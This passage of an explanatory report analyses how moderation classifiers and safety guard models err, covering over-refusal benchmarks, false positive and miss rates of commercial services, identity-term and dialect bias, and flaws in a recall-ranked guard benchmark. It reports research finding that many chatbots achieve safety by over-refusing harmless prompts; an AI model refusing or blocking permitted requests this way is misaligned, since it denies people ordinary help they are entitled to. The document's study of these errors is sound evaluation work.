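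To test a guard model, evaluators use the same prompts but count flags instead of refusals, which gives a false positive rate on deliberately difficult text.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process to get a much larger set. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrite each into five prompts that should be harmless but still look suspicious. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, which left 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. The researchers also made a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three large or recent models had refused, and a set of 600 toxic prompts to catch models that accept everything.

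Across 32 chatbots of the time, refusal rates for toxic prompts and for hard safe prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. Most of these models achieved their safety by over-refusing, although newer models tended to over-refuse less than older ones.

Some OR-Bench prompts labelled safe are probably harmful. On a sample checked by experts, the three voting models accepted 16% of the toxic prompts and 96% of the safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic. The share may be higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. When a guard correctly flags one of these mislabelled prompts, the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

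### How often current guard models over-flag

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports the share of prompts that several guard models flagged on both benchmarks. It also reports this share for Alpaca (simple instructions) and WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), which are meant to represent harmless everyday use.

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
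| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Alibaba also makes the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard models. The Qwen3Guard rates count the label "controversial" as unsafe, which raises them.

The two over-refusal benchmarks rank the models differently. WildGuard has the lowest over-refusal rate on XSTest but nearly the highest on OR-Bench, where YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest. XSTest is also small enough that a few prompts can affect the comparison. Islam and colleagues report a rate of 4.0% for their guard and 4.8% for the slower model it learned from, which writes out its reasoning, a difference of two prompts out of 250.

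Published OR-Bench rates vary even more with the choice of prompts. Among the 35 guard models that Oblakov and colleagues tested, the median false positive rate was 10% on XSTest and 58% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The single-digit rates in the table probably come from the easier main set. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) likewise reports that Llama Guard rejected only 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. An OR-Bench rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the subset. A low rate also does not by itself show that a filter is good. The attack detector JBShield rejected none of the same 1,000 prompts, which *HE-Guardrail* attributes to a more permissive detection rule.

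To predict precision, an operator needs the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, which differs widely between the two everyday sets. At 90% recall on a service where 1% of prompts are harmful, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B would have a precision of about 69% if it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, as on Alpaca, and about 7% if it wrongly flagged 13%, as on WildChat.

Some of the WildChat flags may be correct. *PGuard* treats the set as benign, but Wu and colleagues took only the WildChat prompts that the dataset's makers had labelled safe, which implies that others were not. Still, PolyGuard flagged 9% of the safe prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, and most of the safe prompts in that test came from WildChat, so many of its WildChat flags are probably false alarms.

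Real prompts are more varied than Alpaca's instructions, and a guard can do much worse on an unfamiliar kind of text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless replies in one of its developers' Russian test sets. In another, where the harmless replies came from role-play conversations that had begun as jailbreak attempts, it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 (56%).

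## Why one classifier over-flags some text and misses harm in other text

Like HiveTraceGuard-Pro, other filters have false positive rates that depend heavily on the kind of text. When a toxicity classifier's false positive rate rises from one dataset to another, its miss rate often falls, so the same classifier can be too strict on one dataset and too lenient on another. This is partly because the people who made the datasets had different ideas of what is harmful.

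### What counts as harmful in five datasets

Five English datasets appear often in tests of toxicity classifiers. They include OLID, Zampieri and colleagues' collection of offensive tweets, and SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

| Dataset | Text | What counts as harmful | Who labelled it | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Tweets | Insults, threats or any profanity | Crowd workers | About 33% |
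| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Hateful or offensive posts, as opposed to normal ones | At least three annotators per post | About 59% |
| Civil Comments | Reader comments on news sites | Toxic comments | Several annotators per comment | About 50% in the audit below |
| SBIC | Posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites | Offensive posts, including those that imply a stereotype | Several annotators per post | About 25% if all annotators must agree |
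| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups, written by a language model | Toxic statements, mostly without slurs | Partly automatic, with human labels for a subset | About 50% |

The shares follow from error rates that later testers published, so they can differ from those in the original releases.

A tweet with profanity aimed at nobody counts as harmful in OLID but may count as normal in HateXplain. ToxiGen and SBIC contain a lot of implicit hate, meaning hateful text that uses no slur or profanity. For example, one ToxiGen statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, and a filter that looks for bad language would let it through. HateXplain and Civil Comments consist largely of explicit abuse and harmless text.

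Each post in SBIC has an offensiveness score from 0 to 1, and whoever uses the dataset chooses a label threshold, the score at which a post counts as harmful. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used SBIC to test AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. They counted only posts with a score of 1 as hateful, and AutoMod caught 19% of them. When they lowered the label threshold to include posts on which annotators disagreed, recall fell below 19%, although the filter had not changed.

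### Five services on four datasets

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries based on the ToxiGen, SBIC, Civil Comments and HateXplain datasets. The samples ranged from 7,800 texts for ToxiGen to 50,000 for Civil Comments.

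The services use different categories, so the auditors picked the ones that best matched each dataset's definition and took the highest score among them. They describe all four samples as half harmful, though their accuracy figures imply 59% for HateXplain. For ToxiGen and Civil Comments, they kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This removed many of the hardest cases, so the results for those two datasets are probably better than a platform would get on similar text.

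Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
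| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The published accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that the service missed about 54% of the toxic statements.

On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged about one harmless statement in 80 and missed three-quarters of the toxic ones. On HateXplain, it flagged more than two in five harmless posts and missed only a fifth of the harmful ones. Someone who tested it on only one of these datasets would call it far too lenient or far too strict, depending on which they used.

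The other four services also had a higher false positive rate and a lower miss rate on HateXplain than on ToxiGen, so the reversal is not specific to Perspective. Google's service also flagged a lot of harmless text in every dataset. In Civil Comments, it caught 98% of the toxic texts but flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

A classifier can rank texts well and still make many errors because its decision threshold is in the wrong place. Testers can measure the ranking independently of the threshold with AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

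OpenAI's service ranked texts about equally well in both datasets, with an AUC of 87.2% on ToxiGen and 87.3% on HateXplain. Yet it missed about 54% of the harmful texts in ToxiGen and 9% in HateXplain. The most likely reason is that scores are generally lower on ToxiGen, where few texts contain slurs, and higher on HateXplain, where even many harmless posts contain rude words. The same threshold would then be too high for ToxiGen and too low for HateXplain.

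Perspective's AUC was 82.9% on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the toxic statements it missed. On HateXplain its AUC was only 70.2%, so no threshold would have separated harmful posts from harmless ones well.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of dataset. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that return a label or a probability instead of writing an answer. They left out HateXplain's hateful posts, so the models had to tell offensive posts from normal ones. One model, Laya, gave very different results depending on how the researchers asked the question.

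| Laya | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OLID, choosing a label | 62.2% | 43.0% |
| HateXplain, choosing a label | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| OLID, probability above 0.5 | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| HateXplain, probability above 0.5 | 48.5% | 70.1% |

On HateXplain, Laya had a precision of 72.3% but a recall of only 6.1%, so it missed 94% of the offensive posts. Asking it for a probability raised recall to 70.1%, but also raised the false positive rate from about 2% to 54%, as calculated from the published rates. The low recall was therefore due to the operating point, not a limit on what Laya could catch. Still, Laya was a poor filter for these posts at either point. About 42% of them were offensive, so flagging posts at random would have given a precision of 42%, not far below the 48.5% Laya had when asked for a probability.

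Mazzoni and Failla also tested Detoxify, a free family of toxicity classifiers trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify's errors changed in the same way as Perspective's. At a threshold of 0.5, the recall of its multilingual version rose from 55% on OLID to 66% on HateXplain, while its precision fell from 81% to 50%. Prevalence cannot explain the fall, because offensive posts were more common in the HateXplain sample, which should have raised precision. The false positive rate must have risen from about 6% to about 49%.

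### Different definitions and different text

Some of the errors in the audit are disagreements about what is harmful. "Loser" and "coward" were among the words that did most to push harmless HateXplain posts over Perspective's threshold. A post that calls someone a loser may well be toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but HateXplain's annotators could call it normal. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the classifier and the dataset have different targets.

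The labels can also be wrong. Two of the auditors read a sample of the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and 11% of its supposed misses to be harmless. They were unsure about roughly another 11% to 12% of cases.

The mismatch is larger when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something else. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which human coders marked political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 against the coders' labels did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. They also found that Jigsaw's annotation scheme didn't match its public definition of toxicity. Under that definition, a toxic comment must be rude or unreasonable and must also be likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label if a comment met only one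 of these two conditions.

Even with a shared definition, a classifier tends to do best on text like its training data. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. The Civil Comments result is in line with the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw reports from its own tests. Comments in Civil Comments are also longer, averaging 48 words against 18 or 19 in ToxiGen and HateXplain, and the auditors suggest that the extra text helped all five services.

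### Identity terms as a shortcut

The auditors attribute the errors mainly to the services relying too much on identity terms, such as "black", "gay" or "Muslim". A service that treats such a word as evidence of hate will flag harmless sentences containing it, and may also miss hateful text that avoids it.

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the auditors changed only the identity term. They compared scores for about 25,700 pairs of short artificial sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain posts. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average. If the "straight" version of a harmless sentence scored 0.30, the same increase would put the "gay" version at 0.54, above a threshold of 0.5.

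The effect was usually larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. OpenAI's service showed the least bias and Amazon's showed the most overall, especially for words about Muslims and Jews.

A classifier can learn this shortcut from its training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the auditors' neutral identity terms had a hateful label. With training data like this, treating the word itself as a sign of hate usually gives the right answer. The classifier then makes mistakes on a site where people mention their religion or sexuality in ordinary conversation.

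The auditors examined real errors with SHAP, a method that hides words in a text to estimate how much each one contributed to the score. Identity terms such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" helped push harmless texts over the threshold, while pleasant or neutral words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped keep hateful statements below it.

The auditors then sorted about 2,000 of the errors by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of each service's false positives. Another 9% to 35% described hateful events or topics without endorsing them. Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% used an unusual name for the target group. The auditors consulted the SHAP results while sorting, so the manual check does not independently confirm those results.

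Identity terms explain Perspective's errors less well than they explain the other services' errors. ToxiGen's harmless statements are also about minority groups, yet Perspective flagged only 1.2% of them. Its most common type of false positive, at 23%, was a text that contained a slur or swear word but was not hateful.

### Who bears the errors

In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon and colleagues, reported that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They also built a test set of 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, that repeats the same phrases with different identity terms. The audit took its artificial sentences from this set. Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues call this degree of openness rare among commercial providers.

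Later results suggest that Perspective reduced the problem but did not solve it. HateCheck, a set of tests that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, found that Perspective sometimes over-flagged particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them. In the 2024 audit, Perspective had the smallest share of false positives from neutral mentions of a group. But in the word-swapping test, all five services, including Perspective, gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQ terms.

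The audit shows that the main error can be false alarms for one group and misses for another. The services tended to over-flag text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. In the word-swapping test, terms for Latino people often lowered the score compared with terms for white people. The auditors think hateful examples about these groups are too rare in the training data.

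The services often flagged harmless posts about LGBTQ people and missed implicit hate against them. A single error rate for the whole dataset hides differences between groups. However, some of the audit's group samples were small, such as the 130 Civil Comments texts about Latino people and the 202 ToxiGen statements about women, so small gaps between groups may be due to chance.

### Dialect

A filter can also penalise people for how they write. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with labels such as "abusive" or "hateful" in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets flagged harmless tweets in the dialect more often. They did so from spelling and grammar, without any information about who had written the tweets.

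A more recent test suggests the gap has persisted in at least one widely used model. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran 20,000 tweets through toxic-bert, a free classifier from the makers of Detoxify. Half the tweets were probably in African American English and half in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. The model flagged more of the African American English tweets at almost every threshold, so moving the threshold would not have removed the gap.

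The study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to dialect alone. Another model assigned the dialect labels, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The African American English tweets also scored more than twice as high for obscenity, so some of the gap may come from swearing. A stronger test would compare the same sentence in both dialects, such as "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying", but the study reports no scores for such pairs.

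Hartmann and colleagues write in their review that Perspective also over-flagged African American English. Jigsaw did not publish who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the text they saw. Using such a filter to clean training data can also remove harmless examples of the dialect.

### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves as a joke or a term of pride. Other people quote hateful remarks to criticise them, which is known as counter-speech. Both uses contain words that a classifier associates with hate, but their meaning depends on who is speaking and what came before. Perspective scored each text without information about the author, the target or the earlier conversation, so it often could not distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack.

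In the audit, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's and 6% of Amazon's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These shares understate the problem for the people affected, because most users rarely post either kind of text. A filter with a low overall false positive rate might still block a gay user's messages every day if that user often uses a reclaimed slur with friends.

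### A language with less training data

Errors can also depend on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked only the English version.

*A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (Assoudi, 2025) compared four classifiers on about 630 comments in Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, about half of which were toxic. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published results.

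| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 47% | About 16% |
| Mistral | About 47% | About 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | Over 60% |
| Typica.ai | 81% | About 15% |

The OpenAI and Mistral classifiers missed more than half of the toxic comments. Both missed one that says, roughly, that someone is neither a man nor a woman and that God should curse whoever raised him. Claude 3 Haiku, a small general-purpose language model from 2024, caught that comment and almost all the other toxic comments, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones.

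Typica.ai trained its classifier specifically on Darija, and it had far higher recall than OpenAI's at about the same false positive rate. Assoudi founded Typica.ai, and the test set includes the company's own labels, so the comparison probably favours its product. Even so, the results show that a service can support many languages and miss half of the abuse in one of them.

### Implicit hate on Twitch

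A filter that depends heavily on slurs can miss most hateful text, as Twitch's AutoMod did in a test by Shukla and colleagues. They used bots to post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets in private channels. AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments, even with all its filters for discrimination and slurs set to the strictest level.

AutoMod's recall was 7% on ToxiGen and 6% on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of real posts. On DynaHate, a dataset of texts written to fool classifiers, it flagged 41% of the harmful texts but also 41% of the harmless ones, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

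The researchers then took 110 hateful SBIC comments that AutoMod had missed and checked that none contained a slur. When they replaced the name of the target group with a slur for that group and changed nothing else, AutoMod blocked all 110, so the slurs must have triggered the blocks.

AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. The researchers chose 20 sensitive words or phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a medium setting.

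### What a lower threshold catches

Lowering the threshold of a classifier that relies on slurs and identity terms often catches little of the implicit hate it missed, while catching more explicit abuse and flagging more harmless posts about minorities.

Suppose a site receives 100 explicitly abusive comments, 100 implicitly hateful ones, and 1,000 harmless ones that mention a minority group. (These numbers are also invented.) The classifier gives the highest scores to slurs and moderate scores to identity terms. If an implicitly hateful comment contains neither, it scores about as low as ordinary conversation.

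| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse caught, of 100 | 70 | 94 |
| Implicit hate caught, of 100 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless mentions flagged, of 1,000 | 30 | 250 |
| Recall on all hateful comments | 37% | 52% |

Overall recall rises by 15 percentage points, but 24 of the 30 additional catches are explicit abuse, and the filter still misses 90% of the implicit hate. It also flags more than eight times as many harmless comments about minorities as before. The people the operator wanted to protect may therefore lose more of their own posts and still see most of the implicit hate.

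Twitch's AutoMod also blocked more harmless educational and empowering statements when Shukla and colleagues moved it from the medium setting to the strictest one. The share blocked rose from 89.5% to 98.5%. Stricter settings improved its overall performance by only about 1.1%. Twitch does not explain how the settings work, so they may not correspond exactly to a lower threshold.

A lower threshold can sometimes help catch implicit hate. Perspective's AUC of 82.9% on ToxiGen shows that it usually scored toxic statements higher than harmless ones, even though it scored most toxic statements too low to flag them. An operator whose messages all resembled ToxiGen could catch many more toxic ones with a much lower threshold. But most sites receive a mixture, so the same threshold would also apply to posts like those in HateXplain, where Perspective already flagged 42% of the harmless ones.

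An operator needs a classifier that makes better use of meaning and context to catch more implicit hate with fewer false alarms. General language models given Twitch's guidelines performed better than AutoMod in Shukla and colleagues' comparison.

### Perspective's last weeks

Many of these findings concern Perspective, a service that will close on 31 December 2026. It grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and launched in 2017. It eventually covered 18 languages, and researchers used it to label data and evaluate other models.

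Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for new requests for access or higher limits, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service.

A threshold that worked for one version of Perspective did not always work for another. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers, so the same score could mean something different a year later. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing language models, with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

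Operators who replace Perspective will need to choose new thresholds and test them on their own text. Switching to Detoxify may preserve some of the old errors, because it was trained on Jigsaw's data. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that, after the shutdown, operators can still run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

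## What a ranking by recall shows and hides

Perspective's scores will stay in use after the service ends, because researchers also treat them as the correct answers when testing newer filters. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English prompts. For 85% of these prompts, a Perspective score determined which answer counted as correct.

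Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall because they consider missed harm riskier than a false positive. Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, came first with a recall of 84.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is five times as large, came thirteenth with 24.9%. They call models like it dangerously "conservative", meaning that such models flag content less readily. They do not say how many false positives they would accept to avoid one miss.

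### The prompts and the results

The prompts come from four public datasets. Harsh and colleagues kept only prompts about eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and profanity, and dropped topics such as cybercrime and copyright.

| Dataset | Content | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Naturally occurring text with Perspective scores | 31,583 | 35,938 |
| BeaverTails | Examples labelled by people | 11,553 | 0 |
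| StrongREJECT | Forbidden requests that a chatbot should refuse | 154 | 0 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for testing a model's defences | 103 | 0 |
| Total | | 43,393 (54.7%) | 35,938 (45.3%) |

The next table ranks the models by recall. The last two columns are calculated from the counts above and the published recall and precision.

| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Share of all prompts flagged |
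|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% | 67% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% | 56% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% | 55% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% | 53% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% | 49% |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% | 47% |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% | 46% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% | 49% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% | 56% |
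| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% | 17% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% | 13% |

Qwen Guard, for example, caught about 36,400 of the 43,393 unsafe prompts. Since its precision was 68.8%, it must have flagged about 53,000 prompts in total, of which about 16,500 were safe. That is 46% of all the safe prompts. (A chart in the paper implies higher false positive rates for the other 13 models. The rates above agree with the other measures that the researchers report.)

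The ranking by recall mostly reflects what share of the prompts each model flags. If EthicalEye and PoliteGuard are left out, ranking the models by that share gives the same order.

PoliteGuard is a politeness classifier from Intel, and Harsh and colleagues counted its "impolite" label as unsafe. It flagged 59% of the unsafe prompts and 54% of the safe ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. It still ranks above ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard by recall, although all three were better at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones.

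### Recall by type of harm

Averaged over the 14 models, recall was highest for self-harm and lowest for threats.

| Type of harm | Average recall | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 78% | MD-Judge, 99% |
| Violence | 71% | MD-Judge, 99% |
| Hate speech | 62% | Qwen Guard, 89% |
| Sexual content | 59% | Qwen Guard, 89% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | MD-Judge, 86% |
| Harassment | 54% | EthicalEye, 90% |
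| Profanity | 51% | EthicalEye, 92% |
| Threats | 43% | Qwen Guard, 73% |

This order may reflect the datasets as much as the harms. All 173 self-harm prompts come from BeaverTails, which people labeled. The threats come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, where a line from a crime story could count as a threat if Perspective scored it highly enough. The low average for threats is still a warning for operators worried about them, but it does not show that guard models miss most credible threats.

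A model's overall rank can also mislead an operator who cares about one kind of harm. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks four places above Llama Guard, but it caught only 19% of the violence, while Llama Guard caught 81%. EthicalEye did better on profanity, catching 92% compared with Llama Guard's 12%.

Harsh and colleagues write that Llama Guard misses 19% of "explicit" harm and 83% of "implicit" harm, and suggest that it relies on keywords. The first figure closely matches its average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second closely matches its average for harassment, profanity and threats. If profanity counts as implicit, the keyword explanation is unlikely, because a model that relied on keywords should be good at finding swear words. Llama Guard may instead have been built to find dangerous requests and not rude language.

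### Model size

Harsh and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its recall. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size was 0.21 (p = 0.48). But 14 models are too few to rule out a link. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from these figures, runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The models also came from different makers and differed in many ways besides size.

Comparing classifiers of different sizes within one family removes some of those differences. In the TRACE benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the larger version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.91 on prompts, against 0.84 for the smaller one. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 0.73 and 0.48. Both sizes of YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.88. Size seems to help in some families, but a buyer can't use it to choose between classifiers from different makers.

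### A filter that flags everything

Adding a filter that flags every prompt is a useful check on any ranking. On this benchmark, its recall would be 100%, so it would rank first. Its precision would be 54.7%, the share of prompts that are unsafe.

Such a filter would also do well on scores that combine recall and precision. Its F1 would be 0.707, higher than 8 of the 14 models. Its F2, which gives recall more weight, would be 0.858, higher than the best model's 0.804 (Qwen Guard). If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, the same useless filter would have an F1 of 0.02 and an F2 of 0.05.

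Harsh and colleagues also report an AUC for each model. It almost exactly equals the average of recall and specificity, so they evidently calculated it from yes-or-no labels instead of scores. A filter that flags everything gets 0.5 on this measure. Nemotron comes first with 0.730, and Qwen Guard is seventh with 0.689.

If 1% of a service's prompts were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, Qwen Guard's precision would be about 2%, so about 49 of every 50 flags would be wrong. Nemotron's precision would also be about 2%, gpt-oss-safeguard's would be about 3%, and no model's would reach 4%.

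An ordinary service would probably see better figures than these, because the benchmark's safe prompts are unusually similar to toxic ones. In Alibaba's own tests, a larger Qwen3Guard flagged at most 13% of everyday prompts, far below 46%.

### Perspective's scores as the right answers

Every safe prompt in the benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the false positive rates are measured against labels based on Perspective's scores. The dataset splits each text into a prompt and a continuation, and gives Perspective scores for both parts on several attributes, such as insult and threat. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two parts' scores for each of seven attributes and counted the text as unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5.

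A guard that is better than Perspective can score worse under this rule. Suppose a text contains a veiled racist stereotype and Perspective scored it at 0.2. If a guard recognises the stereotype and flags the text, that counts as a false positive. Such cases could be common, because Perspective missed three-quarters of the toxic statements in one dataset of mostly implicit hate.

The averaging may cause further errors. If a prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the text counts as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts. If the guards did not see the continuations, some were penalized for missing harm in text they never received.

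Many texts also score close to the cut-off. In the published counts, 56% of the texts from RealToxicityPrompts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a change of 0.1 in Perspective's score could reverse their labels. An earlier update to Perspective almost halved the number of toxic prompts in the dataset.

Of the "safe" texts, 79% had Perspective scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Qwen Guard flagged about half of these and about a quarter of the texts that scored 0.3 or less. Nemotron flagged about 37% of the higher-scoring group and 9% of the lower, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 8% and 3%. Most of Qwen Guard's false positives were therefore borderline texts, but it also flagged many with scores low enough to suggest they were fairly harmless.

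The benchmark also barely measures over-refusal, and better labels for RealToxicityPrompts would not change that. The three datasets of harmful examples have no harmless counterparts, so a guard that flagged every request to a chatbot would get a perfect score on them, even though it would also block questions about killing a Python process.

### A label threshold is not a decision threshold

In what they call a threshold sensitivity analysis, Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 to check whether their choice of 0.5 mattered. They varied the label threshold, which determines which texts count as unsafe. They did not change the guards' own decision thresholds, which determine what the guards flag.

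The results for Qwen Guard make the difference clear. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Label threshold 0.3 | Label threshold 0.5 | Label threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are unsafe | 90.6% | 54.7% | 24.4% |
| Recall | 71.2% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Precision | 96.5% | 68.8% | 33.8% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 46% | 59% |
| Prompts flagged | About 53,000 | About 53,000 | About 53,000 |

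Qwen Guard flagged the same roughly 53,000 prompts in every column. Its recall rises from left to right because fewer borderline prompts count as unsafe, and the remaining unsafe prompts are easier to catch. Its precision falls because many of the prompts it flagged now count as safe.

Lowering a filter's decision threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Switching from one model to another can have the same effect, so the two comparisons are easy to confuse. The benchmark compares models at one operating point each. Only a test that moves the threshold shows how much harm a model could catch if it flagged more, or how many false alarms it could avoid if it flagged less.

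Harsh and colleagues also justify the cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there. In their full results, F1 peaks at 0.5 for only three models, and at 0.4 for all of the top five. A peak would not justify the cut-off anyway, because a label threshold is meant to separate harmful text from harmless text, and a higher F1 only means that the labels agree better with the guards being tested.

### The setting that puts Qwen Guard first

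The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines Qwen Guard's middle label, "controversial", as covering text whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. Harsh and colleagues counted all such text as unsafe, but they also report the results of not doing so.

| | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.0% | 46.8% |
| Precision | 68.8% | 89.1% |
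| False positive rate (calculated) | 46% | 7% |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| Rank by recall | 1st | 10th |

Qwen Guard's first place therefore depends on one setting. From these figures, about 30,000 prompts had the "controversial" label, and 53% of them were unsafe by the benchmark's standard. Flagging them all caught about 16,000 more unsafe prompts and added about 14,000 false alarms.

Harsh and colleagues argue that a third label doesn't help because a deployed system must either block a text or allow it. But an operator can turn three labels into two by allowing controversial text. Harsh and colleagues also argue that the extra harm caught outweighs the extra false positives. Whether it does depends on how much worse it is to miss harmful text than to block harmless text, and on how common harmful text is.

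Alibaba's developers created the "controversial" label by training pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged more text than the other. When the two disagreed about a training example, the developers labelled it controversial. An operator can choose the strict mode, which flags controversial text, or the loose mode, which does not.

The better mode depends on the dataset. These are the F1 scores that Alibaba reports for the same 4-billion-parameter model:

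| Dataset of prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
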